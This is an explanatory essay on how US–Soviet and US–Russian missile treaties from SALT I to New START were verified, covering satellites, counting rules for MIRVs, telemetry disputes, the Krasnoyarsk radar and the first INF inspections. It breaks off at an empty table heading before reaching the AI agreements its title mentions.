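# How US–Russian ballistic missile treaties were verified, and what that suggests for AI agreements

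## What the treaties limited and what verification means

From 1972 to 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear missiles by agreement. Neither government trusted the other, so most of the agreements included ways to check compliance. At first each side watched from outside with satellites and radars. From 1988 each side's inspectors also visited the other's missile bases. The last agreement, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding cap on the two countries' long-range weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Washington let the date pass without answering a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally. By mid-November President Trump wanted a new agreement that would include China, but Beijing, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together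 for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), thought it was too early to join.

### Missiles, launchers and warheads

A ballistic missile is a rocket whose engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, after which it coasts along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere, and falls on its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) from a submarine. The launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires the missile. The top of the missile holds one or more re-entry vehicles, cones that each carry one nuclear warhead down through the atmosphere.

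Counting launchers, missiles and warheads gives three different totals, because a country can own more missiles than launchers, and a missile can carry fewer warheads than it has room for. Negotiators also used the term "delivery vehicles", which covers both long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

The gap between the totals widened in the 1970s, when both sides fitted missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which could each go to a different target. After the main engines stop, the missile's top stage manoeuvres and releases the re-entry vehicles one by one on different paths. The Soviet SS-24, a missile that travelled by rail, carried ten.

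MIRVs increased the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can destroy only 50 silos, even if it fires all its missiles. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. In a crisis, both sides then have a reason to fire before their own missiles are destroyed. Good Authority's *Good to Know*, an explainer by political scientists, calls this the temptation to "use or lose".

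They also made counting harder. A satellite can photograph a silo, but the photograph doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. START I, the 1991 treaty, therefore used a counting rule under which the parties attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile and counted every missile of that type as carrying that many.

The treaties focused on launchers and missiles instead of warheads partly because of size. A silo stays where it is and a submarine takes years to build in a known yard, while *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) names the warhead as the obvious example of an object that is small, easy to hide and hard to find. The other reason was military. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the negotiators wanted above all to rule out a disarming first strike, and a warhead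 in a storage bunker cannot take part in one. Nikolai Sokov, one of the paper's co-authors, helped negotiate the INF Treaty and START I for Moscow. The treaties therefore dealt with warheads only indirectly, through the number that missiles carried or were counted as carrying. START I required the parties to destroy surplus missiles and launchers but let them keep the warheads.

This made breakout possible, meaning a rapid move past the limits, because a country could load spare warheads from storage onto missiles with room for more. Ifft wrote in 2014 that no agreement had ever constrained warheads in storage, and none has done so since.

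### Who collects, who judges, who responds

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, divides treaty verification into five parts. The first is clear treaty wording, because nobody can judge compliance with a vague limit. Satellites, radars and inspectors then gather data. Analysts sort the data and compare sources, but some uncertainty remains however hard they work. Officials next decide whether the evidence shows compliance, which the briefing describes as an essentially political step. If they decide that it does not, their government has to choose a response.

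Monitoring is collecting information, verification is judging from it whether a party is complying, and enforcement is responding to violations. These terms are often used loosely. Ifft, for example, distinguishes monitoring from verification but then uses the words interchangeably. The distinction is still useful because each job can fail while the others work. Good photographs do not help a government judge compliance if the treaty never defined the object they show. A government can also judge correctly but have no response ready.

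Enforcement was always weak because no court has authority over two sovereign states. A government that finds a violation can raise it in private, build up its own forces to offset the other side's advantage, or leave the treaty. Ifft thinks the response to violations has probably been the weakest aspect of verification regimes in general. In the 1970s and 1980s, some American critics expected Washington to lack either the weapons or the will to respond to Soviet cheating, so they opposed the treaties no matter how well the United States could monitor compliance.

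The absence of a court also makes it easier for governments to respond to suspected violations. Milburn and Watman (1979) pointed out in *SALT II: Verification*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, that a government doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can act on a suspicion, ask the other side for an explanation, and treat an evasive reply as further evidence.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

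No monitoring system finds everything, so American officials needed a standard for how much detection was enough. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. They graded that confidence on a scale. The Congressional Research Service (1982) lists five levels, from high to very low, and refers to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's 1979 Senate testimony on SALT II.

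A hypothetical case shows why the definition includes the words "militarily significant." Two countries agree to keep no more than 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one of them secretly builds ten more. Its rival still has 1,000, some of them at sea where nobody can find them. With 1,010 warheads, the cheating country can do almost nothing in an attack that it could not do with 1,000. But a thousand hidden missiles would double its force and give it two warheads for every missile on the other side, the ratio an attacker needed in the silo example above.

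Hiding a thousand missiles is also much harder than hiding ten. Suppose satellites have a 1 percent chance each year of spotting any given hidden missile, independent of the others. The chance of finding at least one of ten in a year is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. For a thousand, it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. A factory that makes 100 missiles a year would also need ten years to build the thousand, so a rival that discovered the fraud in the third year would have plenty of time to react.

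Milburn and Watman made a similar calculation for a new type of missile. After research, which outsiders can hardly see, a weapon has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. They estimated that even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of detecting each of these four stages, its chance of missing all of them would be about 6 percent. Both calculations assume that each chance of detection is independent of the others. That assumption is generous, because a state that has worked out how to fool a satellite at the test range may well fool it at the factory too. Extra copies of an old missile also need less testing than a new design, so there are fewer opportunities to detect them.

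The advantage gained by cheating depends as much on the limit as on the number of missiles hidden. Under a cap of 20 missiles, the same ten hidden ones would be a 50 percent advantage. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a United Nations handbook, explains that a total ban is almost always easier to check than a limit, because a single sighting of the weapon proves a violation and nobody has to count.

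Officials under President Reagan rejected "adequate" verification as too lax. They believed that Moscow broke treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring these violations hurt the United States politically. Their new standard, "effective" verification, kept the old test and added that the United States should also detect lesser violations that might call for a political response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* went further, arguing that the existing treaties had failed to deter Soviet violations and that these were often militarily significant. It gave the SS-25 missile as one of the worst examples.

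The two standards were similar in practice. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, defended the INF Treaty in terms that an official of the 1970s could have used. He told senators that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without Washington seeing some sign of it.

Both standards depend on what one thinks the other side wants, so neither is purely technical. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the new Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither country had an interest in evading it. His argument relied on the administration's changed view of Russia rather than on any improvement in American satellites.

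### Showing enough without showing everything

An inspector who looks under a missile's nose to count the warheads may also learn about the missile's design. Data gathered at a distance can also reveal more than is needed to check a treaty. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a Cold War study of verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this problem with telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The other side could use telemetry to work out the missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can lift, which SALT II limited. Telemetry also helped them estimate the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit but military planners very much wanted to know.

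Each government wants to learn a lot about the other's forces and reveal little about its own. But inspection rights are normally mutual, so each must accept the same inspections it demands. People within each country also disagree about this trade-off. When the US Senate debated New START in 2010, some critics doubted that the treaty would provide enough information about Russian forces, and others worried that it would reveal too much about American ones.

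Negotiators had some flexibility because verifying a treaty takes less information than planning a war. Milburn and Watman turned this into a principle they called relevance, which holds that an inspector needs to know only what bears on a limit in the treaty. Hosts can therefore cover equipment that the treaty does not concern, or restrict inspectors to part of a site. Scientists have also worked on information barriers for warheads, which are devices that measure a secret object and show the inspector only a yes or a no.

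### The tools and the commissions

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Both countries would have run them for ordinary intelligence even without a treaty, and they relied mainly on NTM to verify every agreement. In the treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's NTM or deliberately hide things from them. The agreements of the 1970s never define NTM. SIPRI reports that the Americans did not want to list their more sensitive systems for the Soviets to see, and that a partial list might have left any system not listed unprotected.

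Data exchanges came next. Each side declares the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited items, and notifies the other when something moves or changes. A declaration does not prove much by itself, since a country can lie in it, but it gives the other side specific claims to check. Once a country has listed every missile at every base, an unlisted missile found anywhere is evidence of a violation.

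Inspections test whether the declared data are accurate. Mayhew and colleagues describe a system in which inspectors check only a selection of the data, enough for an acceptable chance of catching an error. On a short-notice inspection, the inspectors name the site too late for the hosts to remove anything. The parties to START I meant inspections to confirm what they already knew from NTM and declarations, not to serve as an independent source.

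Most of the agreements also set up a standing commission, where officials from both sides met to argue over ambiguous evidence. For the SALT agreements, this was the Standing Consultative Commission. Its work was so confidential that senators questioned the current and former American commissioners in a secret hearing in September 1979. They released the text six weeks later as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Mayhew and colleagues think the privacy is useful, because a government that has made an accusation in public finds it hard to accept an explanation. The Heritage Foundation, however, listed the belief that the commission would promote compliance among the false assumptions behind SALT.

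The table lists the agreements. Most of the dates and limits come from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Between October 1977 and December 1994, no treaty in force capped intercontinental missiles, although for some of those years both governments said they would observe SALT II.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Main limit | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
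| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | October 1972 to June 2002 | 200 missile-defence interceptors each, later 100 | NTM |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | October 1972 to October 1977 | No new ICBM silos; at most 1,764 US and 2,568 Soviet ICBM and SLBM launchers | NTM |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | **Never in force** | 2,250 delivery vehicles each | NTM, with a simple shared database |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | June 1988 to August 2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | NTM, data exchanges, inspections, monitors at a factory gate |
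| START I | 31 July 1991 | December 1994 to December 2009 | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads under the counting rules | NTM, data exchanges, inspections, monitors at factory gates, shared telemetry |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | **Never in force** | 3,000 to 3,500 deployed warheads; no MIRVs on ICBMs | NTM and inspections (planned) |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | 24 May 2002 | June 2003 to February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | None of its own; START I's measures until 2009 |
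| New START | 8 April 2010 | February 2011 to February 2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | NTM, data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year |

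## SALT I, the ABM Treaty and SALT II: limits checked from a distance

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969 and produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement, or SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the interceptors and radars used to shoot down incoming missiles. SALT II followed in 1979. None of the three gave either side the right to send inspectors to the other's territory. According to the State Department history *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, an agreement without such access was possible only after intensive research into ways of verifying it.

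### Why Moscow refused inspectors

The Soviet government had not always objected to inspection. Kokeyev and Androsov, who both worked at the Soviet foreign ministry, report in *Verification* (1990) that in 1928 Moscow proposed a disarmament treaty with international on-site inspection, but that Washington would not tolerate foreign inspectors.

The atomic bomb reversed these positions. Through the 1950s and 1960s the United States had a much larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared that if inspectors came before anyone disarmed, the Americans would learn exactly where Soviet bases were and might then destroy the Soviet force in a first strike. They rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for this reason. They wanted disarmament to come first, and in 1959 Khrushchev offered inspectors free access to every relevant site, but only once all countries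 had disarmed completely.

At the nuclear test-ban talks in 1960, Moscow did offer to allow three inspections a year on its territory, while Washington and London insisted on 20. But Moscow still refused to allow inspectors at missile bases.

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and the old argument was much weaker. Kokeyev and Androsov call the continued refusal an anachronism and think the two sides could have agreed on better verification in that decade. They were writing for a government that had just reversed the policy, so they had some reason to judge their predecessors harshly. But the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions that Moscow signed in 1976 is good evidence for their view, because it gave the other side access to the explosion sites.

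Satellites could observe a country whether or not it admitted inspectors, so the negotiators limited objects that satellites could find and count.

### Silos, submarine tubes and radars

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It doesn't state how many launchers each side already had. Kokeyev and Androsov give 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The agreement contained no Soviet declaration for the Americans to check, so they had to rely on their own count.

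The negotiators did write down numbers for submarines. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. They started at 656 and 740 tubes, and each had to retire an older launcher for every tube it added above that level. Histories usually quote an American total of 1,764 launchers, which is the sum of 1,054 land-based launchers and 710 tubes. The United States could never have reached that total, because adding 54 tubes meant retiring 54 old launchers, which kept the total at 1,710.

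Limits on size caused more trouble than limits on number. A heavy missile can lift more warheads, so the agreement banned converting silos for light ICBMs into silos for heavy ones. But the Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition of "heavy". On the day of signing, the Americans announced that they would count as heavy any ICBM with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service, but this definition bound only the United States. The Soviet Union later replaced the light SS-11 with the bigger SS-19. A document in the CIA Reading Room lists this first among alleged violations of SALT I. But according to minutes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told colleagues that the two sides had never agreed on what a heavy ICBM was.

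The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that Moscow left such terms open on purpose, to protect weapons it was already developing. That is plausible for the SS-19, since a missile of that size takes years to design. Either way, the Americans could see the new missile by satellite but had no agreed rule for judging whether it was allowed.

SALT II closed this gap and several others, and set equal ceilings for both sides. The table compares those ceilings with the forces that the two governments declared for 1 November 1978, using the treaty and its annexes in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

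| What counts | Ceiling for each side | United States, 1978 | Soviet Union, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 576 |

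To get down to 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 34. This time Moscow declared its own numbers, but only as totals for each category, with no list of bases. American analysts could compare those totals with satellite counts but could not check them site by site.

The treaty also settled the argument about heavy missiles by giving both sides an agreed definition. Its annexes name the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light ICBMs, so any ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight counted as heavy. The Soviet Union kept the SS-19.

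The negotiators also tightened the rule on silo size. In 1972 they had agreed that silo dimensions would not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent, but they did not make clear whether both width and depth could increase by that much. A silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II capped the increase in volume at 32 percent, the equivalent of making a silo 15 percent wider but no deeper (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

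The ABM Treaty limited where each side could build missile defences. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed each side to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Interceptors are fairly small and a factory could produce them quickly, but a defence of the whole country would also need very large radars to track incoming warheads and guide the interceptors. The treaty restricted these radars too, because they take years to build in plain view.

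Early-warning radars, which detect an attack as it approaches, had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that a radar placed there cannot follow missiles as they fly over the country behind it, so it cannot be used to direct a nationwide defence.

A further rule covered other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. A radar with an average power of 30,000 watts and a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. The rule exempted radars for tracking objects in space and radars that served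 as NTM. Both exemptions depended on a radar's purpose, which a photograph doesn't show, and Moscow would later use the space-tracking exemption.

### The three rules that protected the satellites

All three agreements contain a nearly identical short article on verification. In it, each side agrees to use its national technical means (NTM) in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other's NTM, and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification.

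The first rule allowed each side to watch the other from orbit, though it would not have excused a spy plane in Soviet airspace. The second banned attacking or blinding a satellite that was checking the treaty. The third was the hardest to apply, because armies hide things for many reasons and the rule banned only deliberate concealment that interfered with checking a treaty limit. It also did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

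Covers over missile silos show why the wording mattered. A crew working on an open silo might put up a shelter against snow, and then nobody could see from above whether they were repairing the silo or widening it for a bigger missile. The 1972 agreement did not mention shelters, so any complaint about one had to rest on the general rule and show that the exception for current practices did not apply. SALT II explicitly prohibited shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification, so a small rain cover could stay. Somebody still had to decide when a cover was too big, but that decision no longer depended on the builder's motives.

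Submarine yards were harder to check because the exception let a yard that had always assembled its submarines indoors go on doing so. To limit the effect of this, the American delegation made another unilateral statement six days before the signing. It stressed the importance it attached to the rule against concealment for submarines at their berths or fitting out, the stage after launch when workers install the remaining equipment. The accusers' list in the CIA Reading Room later included hidden submarine construction, dummy submarines and tunnels for berthing.

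Submarines could be counted because they have to leave the building where they are built, and the negotiators tied the rules to that moment. Under the Interim Agreement, a country had to begin dismantling old launchers when the submarine that replaced them started its sea trials. Under SALT II, a submarine's launch tubes began to count at the same point. American analysts followed the Severodvinsk yard on the White Sea closely. The CIA's *Submarine Launch Procedures at Severodvinsk Shipyard 402* (1985) describes in 20 pages how the yard put submarines in the water.

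Kokeyev and Androsov claim that either side would have immediately detected a single secret silo or missile submarine, because these take so long to build. "Immediately" is probably too strong for a submarine in a covered hall, but the claim seems about right if detection could take a few years.

### Counting MIRVs by type

Satellites couldn't see how many re-entry vehicles a missile carried, but they could observe flight tests, and nobody would trust a MIRV system that had never flown. SALT II therefore counted each missile according to what its type had carried in tests.

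Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one warhead. Similarly, if one launcher of a type had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted towards the MIRV ceilings, except those for testing and training. The Soviet Union had tested its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles in both single-warhead and MIRVed versions, so all of them counted as MIRVed.

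A second rule barred both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more re-entry vehicles than it had carried in a test by 1 May 1979. This meant four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. A side could have cheated by testing a missile that released ten re-entry vehicles and then repeated the release manoeuvre for an eleventh and a twelfth without releasing anything, which would have given its engineers most of the practice they needed. The negotiators anticipated this, so they counted every manoeuvre to aim and release a re-entry vehicle, whether or not the missile released one.

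Distinguishing between launcher types was useful only if satellites could tell them apart. They couldn't at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had MIRVed SS-19s and older SS-11s without MIRVs in silos that looked alike from above. One sentence in an annex to the treaty therefore counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas as MIRVed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two areas have 100 silos, 60 with MIRVed missiles and 40 without. If the Soviet Union could declare only the 60, it could later put MIRVed missiles in the other 40, and satellite photographs would not reveal the change. Because the treaty counts all 100 as MIRVed, a secret swap would not get the Soviet Union any MIRVed missiles beyond its limit. The drawback for the Soviet Union is that 40 places under its ceiling of 820 are taken up by silos without MIRVed missiles. It can make use of those places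 by openly putting MIRVed missiles in the 40 silos, which would also make the count accurate.

So the rule overcounted, but it gave the overcounted side no reason to hide anything. To avoid the problem entirely in future, the negotiators required any silo built, converted or significantly changed after the treaty took effect to show from the outside whether it was for MIRVed missiles. They did something similar for aircraft. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers that shared an airframe with one of its heavy bombers, and it promised to make them visibly different to show that they could not do a bomber's job.

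### Telemetry and the 5 percent rule

SALT II limited some things that photographs could not show, such as throw-weight. The Americans relied heavily on telemetry to check these limits. Telemetry is the data, such as acceleration and fuel use, that a missile radios down during a test flight. Anyone with a good antenna in the right place can record the signal.

The Soviet Union encrypted part of its telemetry. A ban on encryption would have been simple to check, but SALT II compromised by letting each side transmit its telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form, except where this impeded verification of the treaty.

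That exception was nearly impossible to enforce. Soviet engineers knew what was in the encrypted channels. The Americans knew which measurements they needed, but to prove that a particular channel carried them, they would have had to reveal what their listening posts had been getting from it. The Soviets could always reply that the missing data had nothing to do with the treaty. *Soviet noncompliance* includes encryption among the American charges, and the two sides settled the matter only in START I, with an exchange of telemetry.

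The dispute over the SS-25 shows why this mattered. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. It also allowed them to modernise existing types, so it had to define what counted as new. A missile was new if it differed from every existing type in number of stages or kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent.

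Moscow declared the SS-24 as its one new type. It then tested the SS-25, a road-mobile missile with a single warhead, and described it as a modernised version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. Washington said the SS-25 was a second new type, mainly because of its throw-weight.

Five percent is a very small margin to verify from a distance. If an old missile can lift 500 kilograms, a replacement that lifts 520 is legal and one that lifts 530 is not. If analysts can only estimate throw-weight to within 10 percent, they could be off by about 50 kilograms on each missile, twice the increase the rule allows. They also have to estimate the old missile's throw-weight, perhaps from signals recorded many years earlier. Encryption added to the uncertainty, so the Americans could be fairly confident of a violation and still lack evidence that would force Moscow to agree. The negotiators set a finer limit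 than the other side could measure, which in hindsight looks like a mistake.

It is less clear how much the violation mattered, if it was one. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 1984 that SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, so Moscow could gain at most a few years' head start on a second missile. It added that many American defence experts welcomed a mobile missile of this kind.

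### The Standing Consultative Commission and the compliance record

The Americans expected arguments like these. A document in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that by the second week of the talks they had proposed a forum for compliance questions, which became the Standing Consultative Commission. Its members argued over ambiguous evidence and discussed accidental interference with NTM, and either side could volunteer information to clear up a doubt. They also worked out how to dismantle a launcher so that the other side could see it was gone. SALT II gave the commission the job of updating the shared database.

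In its first years the commission seems to have worked reasonably well. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent the Senate an 18-page report on SALT I that drew largely on the commission's proceedings. According to the press article *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, in the CIA Reading Room, he conceded that Moscow had taken full advantage of the loopholes but found no clear-cut violation. Vance was seeking support for SALT II at the time, so he had a motive to be generous. The Senate Intelligence Committee had less of a motive, but it also called the commission a valuable forum, even though it predicted that the Soviet Union would exploit every ambiguity in SALT II and continue nearly all of its concealment.

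The commission depended on governments wanting to use it. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes it as particularly active under President Carter and heavily downplayed in Reagan's first term, when accusations in the press that the Soviets were cheating made useful talks harder.

Both sides dismantled weapons under SALT I and SALT II. Soviet figures that Kokeyev and Androsov reproduce put the totals at 616 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 290 for the United States. Some American accusations concerned the insides or performance of weapons that satellites had already found, such as the SS-25's throw-weight or the range of a bomber. Others arose from loose treaty wording, and a minority alleged a secret stock of missiles. SALT II banned systems for "rapid reload" of ICBM launchers, for example, but as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* complained,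 the text never defined "rapid". The Americans informally took it to mean under 24 hours.

SALT II never became binding. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate. Both governments said they would respect the main limits anyway. In May 1986 the Reagan administration announced it would no longer base its decisions on those limits. It then put a 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles into service, which took the United States over the ceiling of 1,320.

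Kokeyev and Androsov say that the Soviet Union was still keeping to "all the main ceilings" in 1988, but they name only the three that involve MIRVs. They leave out the overall limit of 2,250 delivery vehicles, which was on the American list of violations.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The clearest violation in this period was of the ABM Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States detected a huge early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia. It was neither on the edge of the country nor facing outward. Podvig and Woolf think Soviet planners simply put the convenience of the site ahead of the treaty.

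The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and made the accusation public soon afterwards. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. If this had been true, the 1972 statements would have allowed the radar to stand anywhere. Soviet officials also suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" broad enough to include Krasnoyarsk.

The Soviets also complained that the early-warning radars the United States was building at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England violated the treaty, which allowed such radars only on the periphery of a country's own territory. Podvig and Woolf think the complaint had some technical merit, but Moscow gained nothing from it.

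The radar posed little military danger. It was unsuitable for directing interceptors, and even if it had been suitable, it could have added little to a defence of Soviet territory. But the Reagan administration had political reasons to press the case. It had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles. The plan was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and a Soviet violation helped the administration answer the plan's critics. These political reasons help explain why Washington put so much effort into the accusation, though they did not make it wrong.

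On 5 September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress and a group of experts visit the site. They saw the transmitting and receiving buildings, part of an antenna, and the power and cooling systems. Their findings didn't fully support either side. They largely agreed that the radar would be poor at managing a missile defence, but its position and direction conflicted with the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much use for watching space. Soviet representatives in the commission eventually had to concede this last point, and so lost their main defence of the radar.

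Moscow then backed down in stages. In October 1987 it stopped construction for a year. In the summer of 1988 it offered to dismantle the equipment if the Americans agreed to observe the ABM Treaty as the two sides had signed it in 1972, a condition aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative. Washington would not accept a freeze or the conversion of the radar to another use, and indicated that the Senate was unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union conceded the violation, and Gorbachev wrote to President Bush promising to dismantle the radar without the earlier condition.

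NTM detected the radar while it was still unfinished and showed where it stood and which way it faced, which was enough to check it against the main rule. The admission still came six years after the first complaint. Podvig and Woolf attribute it largely to politics, since by 1989 both governments wanted START and neither had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty over the dispute. They also think it helped that the two sides were arguing about the same facts. Even after the admission, two writers in Moscow, Kokeyev and Androsov, still wrote in 1990 that the radar could not have been used for early warning.

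## The INF Treaty: the first inspections on each other's soil

The members of Congress who toured the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1987 were guests whom Moscow could have turned away. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, gave American inspectors a legal right to enter Soviet missile bases. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, both ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft.

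The dispute started over the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that the Soviet Union began deploying in the mid-1970s. In the 1980s the United States responded by stationing Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe, within range of Soviet territory.

### Gorbachev agrees, and Washington asks for less

Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, accepted intrusive inspections in principle at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place". According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987 2019* (2019), a collection of declassified records, the Soviets surprised them by accepting. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification system that went further than Washington was prepared for. He wanted to sign a second treaty, which would halve long-range weapons,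 before Reagan left office, and verification had looked like the hardest obstacle.

Some of the Americans who pressed for inspections anywhere may never have wanted them. According to an account in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), officials in the Reagan administration made the demand deliberately unrealistic because they hoped to prevent any agreement. Others made it because they were trying to rule out cheating. In ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), an oral history, an American negotiator recalls that whenever his team closed one loophole, it thought of another way to cheat. If a missile could be in any large building, inspectors would need access to all of them.

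Demanding on-site inspections carried no risk for the United States while Moscow was sure to refuse. Once Moscow agreed, American officials had to consider how Soviet officers would use the same right in the United States. *In Focus* (1987), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told reporters in early August 1987 that the intelligence agencies were divided over the prospect of Soviet inspectors walking through American factories. Some of the agencies wanted exemptions from a plan that would have allowed inspections of suspect sites at two hours' notice.

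The same month, American negotiators in Geneva presented a plan with far fewer inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, some officials said the new plan dropped provisions Moscow could have used to spy on Western sites unrelated to arms control. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried that the Soviets would use verification to acquire American technology. Allied governments in Europe also had doubts, since the inspectors would visit bases on their territory.

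Another reason, according to the State Department, was that Gorbachev had just agreed to give up all the missiles, and a total ban needed less checking. That was true, but it doesn't explain why intelligence agencies wanted exemptions. The United States, which had long treated secrecy as a Soviet problem, also had many secrets of its own.

Soviet negotiators seem to have counted on this. In November they held out until the last minutes against a proposal to open missile plants in both countries. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). The Soviets gave in, and the treaty let each side keep resident inspectors at the gates of one factory in the other's country. Inspectors could otherwise visit only places with a declared connection to the banned missiles.

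### Why none is easier to check than a hundred

Until July 1987 the two governments planned to keep 100 warheads each on these missiles, all outside Europe. For the Soviet Union that would have meant 33 SS-20s. If an American satellite had then photographed an SS-20 in Siberia, the missile might have been one of the permitted 33. To show otherwise, analysts would have had to know where all the others were at that moment, which would have been very hard because SS-20s were mobile.

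A cap would also have allowed repairs, crew training and perhaps production to continue, and illegal missiles could have shared depots and factories with legal ones. Under a complete ban, a single SS-20 or test flight after the deadline would prove a violation. The State Department's spokeswoman similarly said in August 1987 that there would be fewer opportunities to cheat once the whole class of missiles and its infrastructure were gone.

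The negotiators also simplified the ban by defining the missiles by range, so an inspector who found a banned missile didn't need to know whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. But the two sides still had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones, and the Soviet Union was building a permitted missile that looked very similar to the SS-20.

### Four kinds of visit

The United States had no organisation that could do this work, so in January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency. It began with 40 people in February (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*). It practised on American bases and sent its first teams to the Soviet Union on 1 July. Its director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been an army attaché in Moscow. He formed twenty teams of ten that included linguists, technical analysts and soldiers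 from the American missile units the treaty was about to disband.

Apart from the residents at the factory gates, the inspectors made four kinds of visit.

| Visit | Purpose | Period | Notice | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
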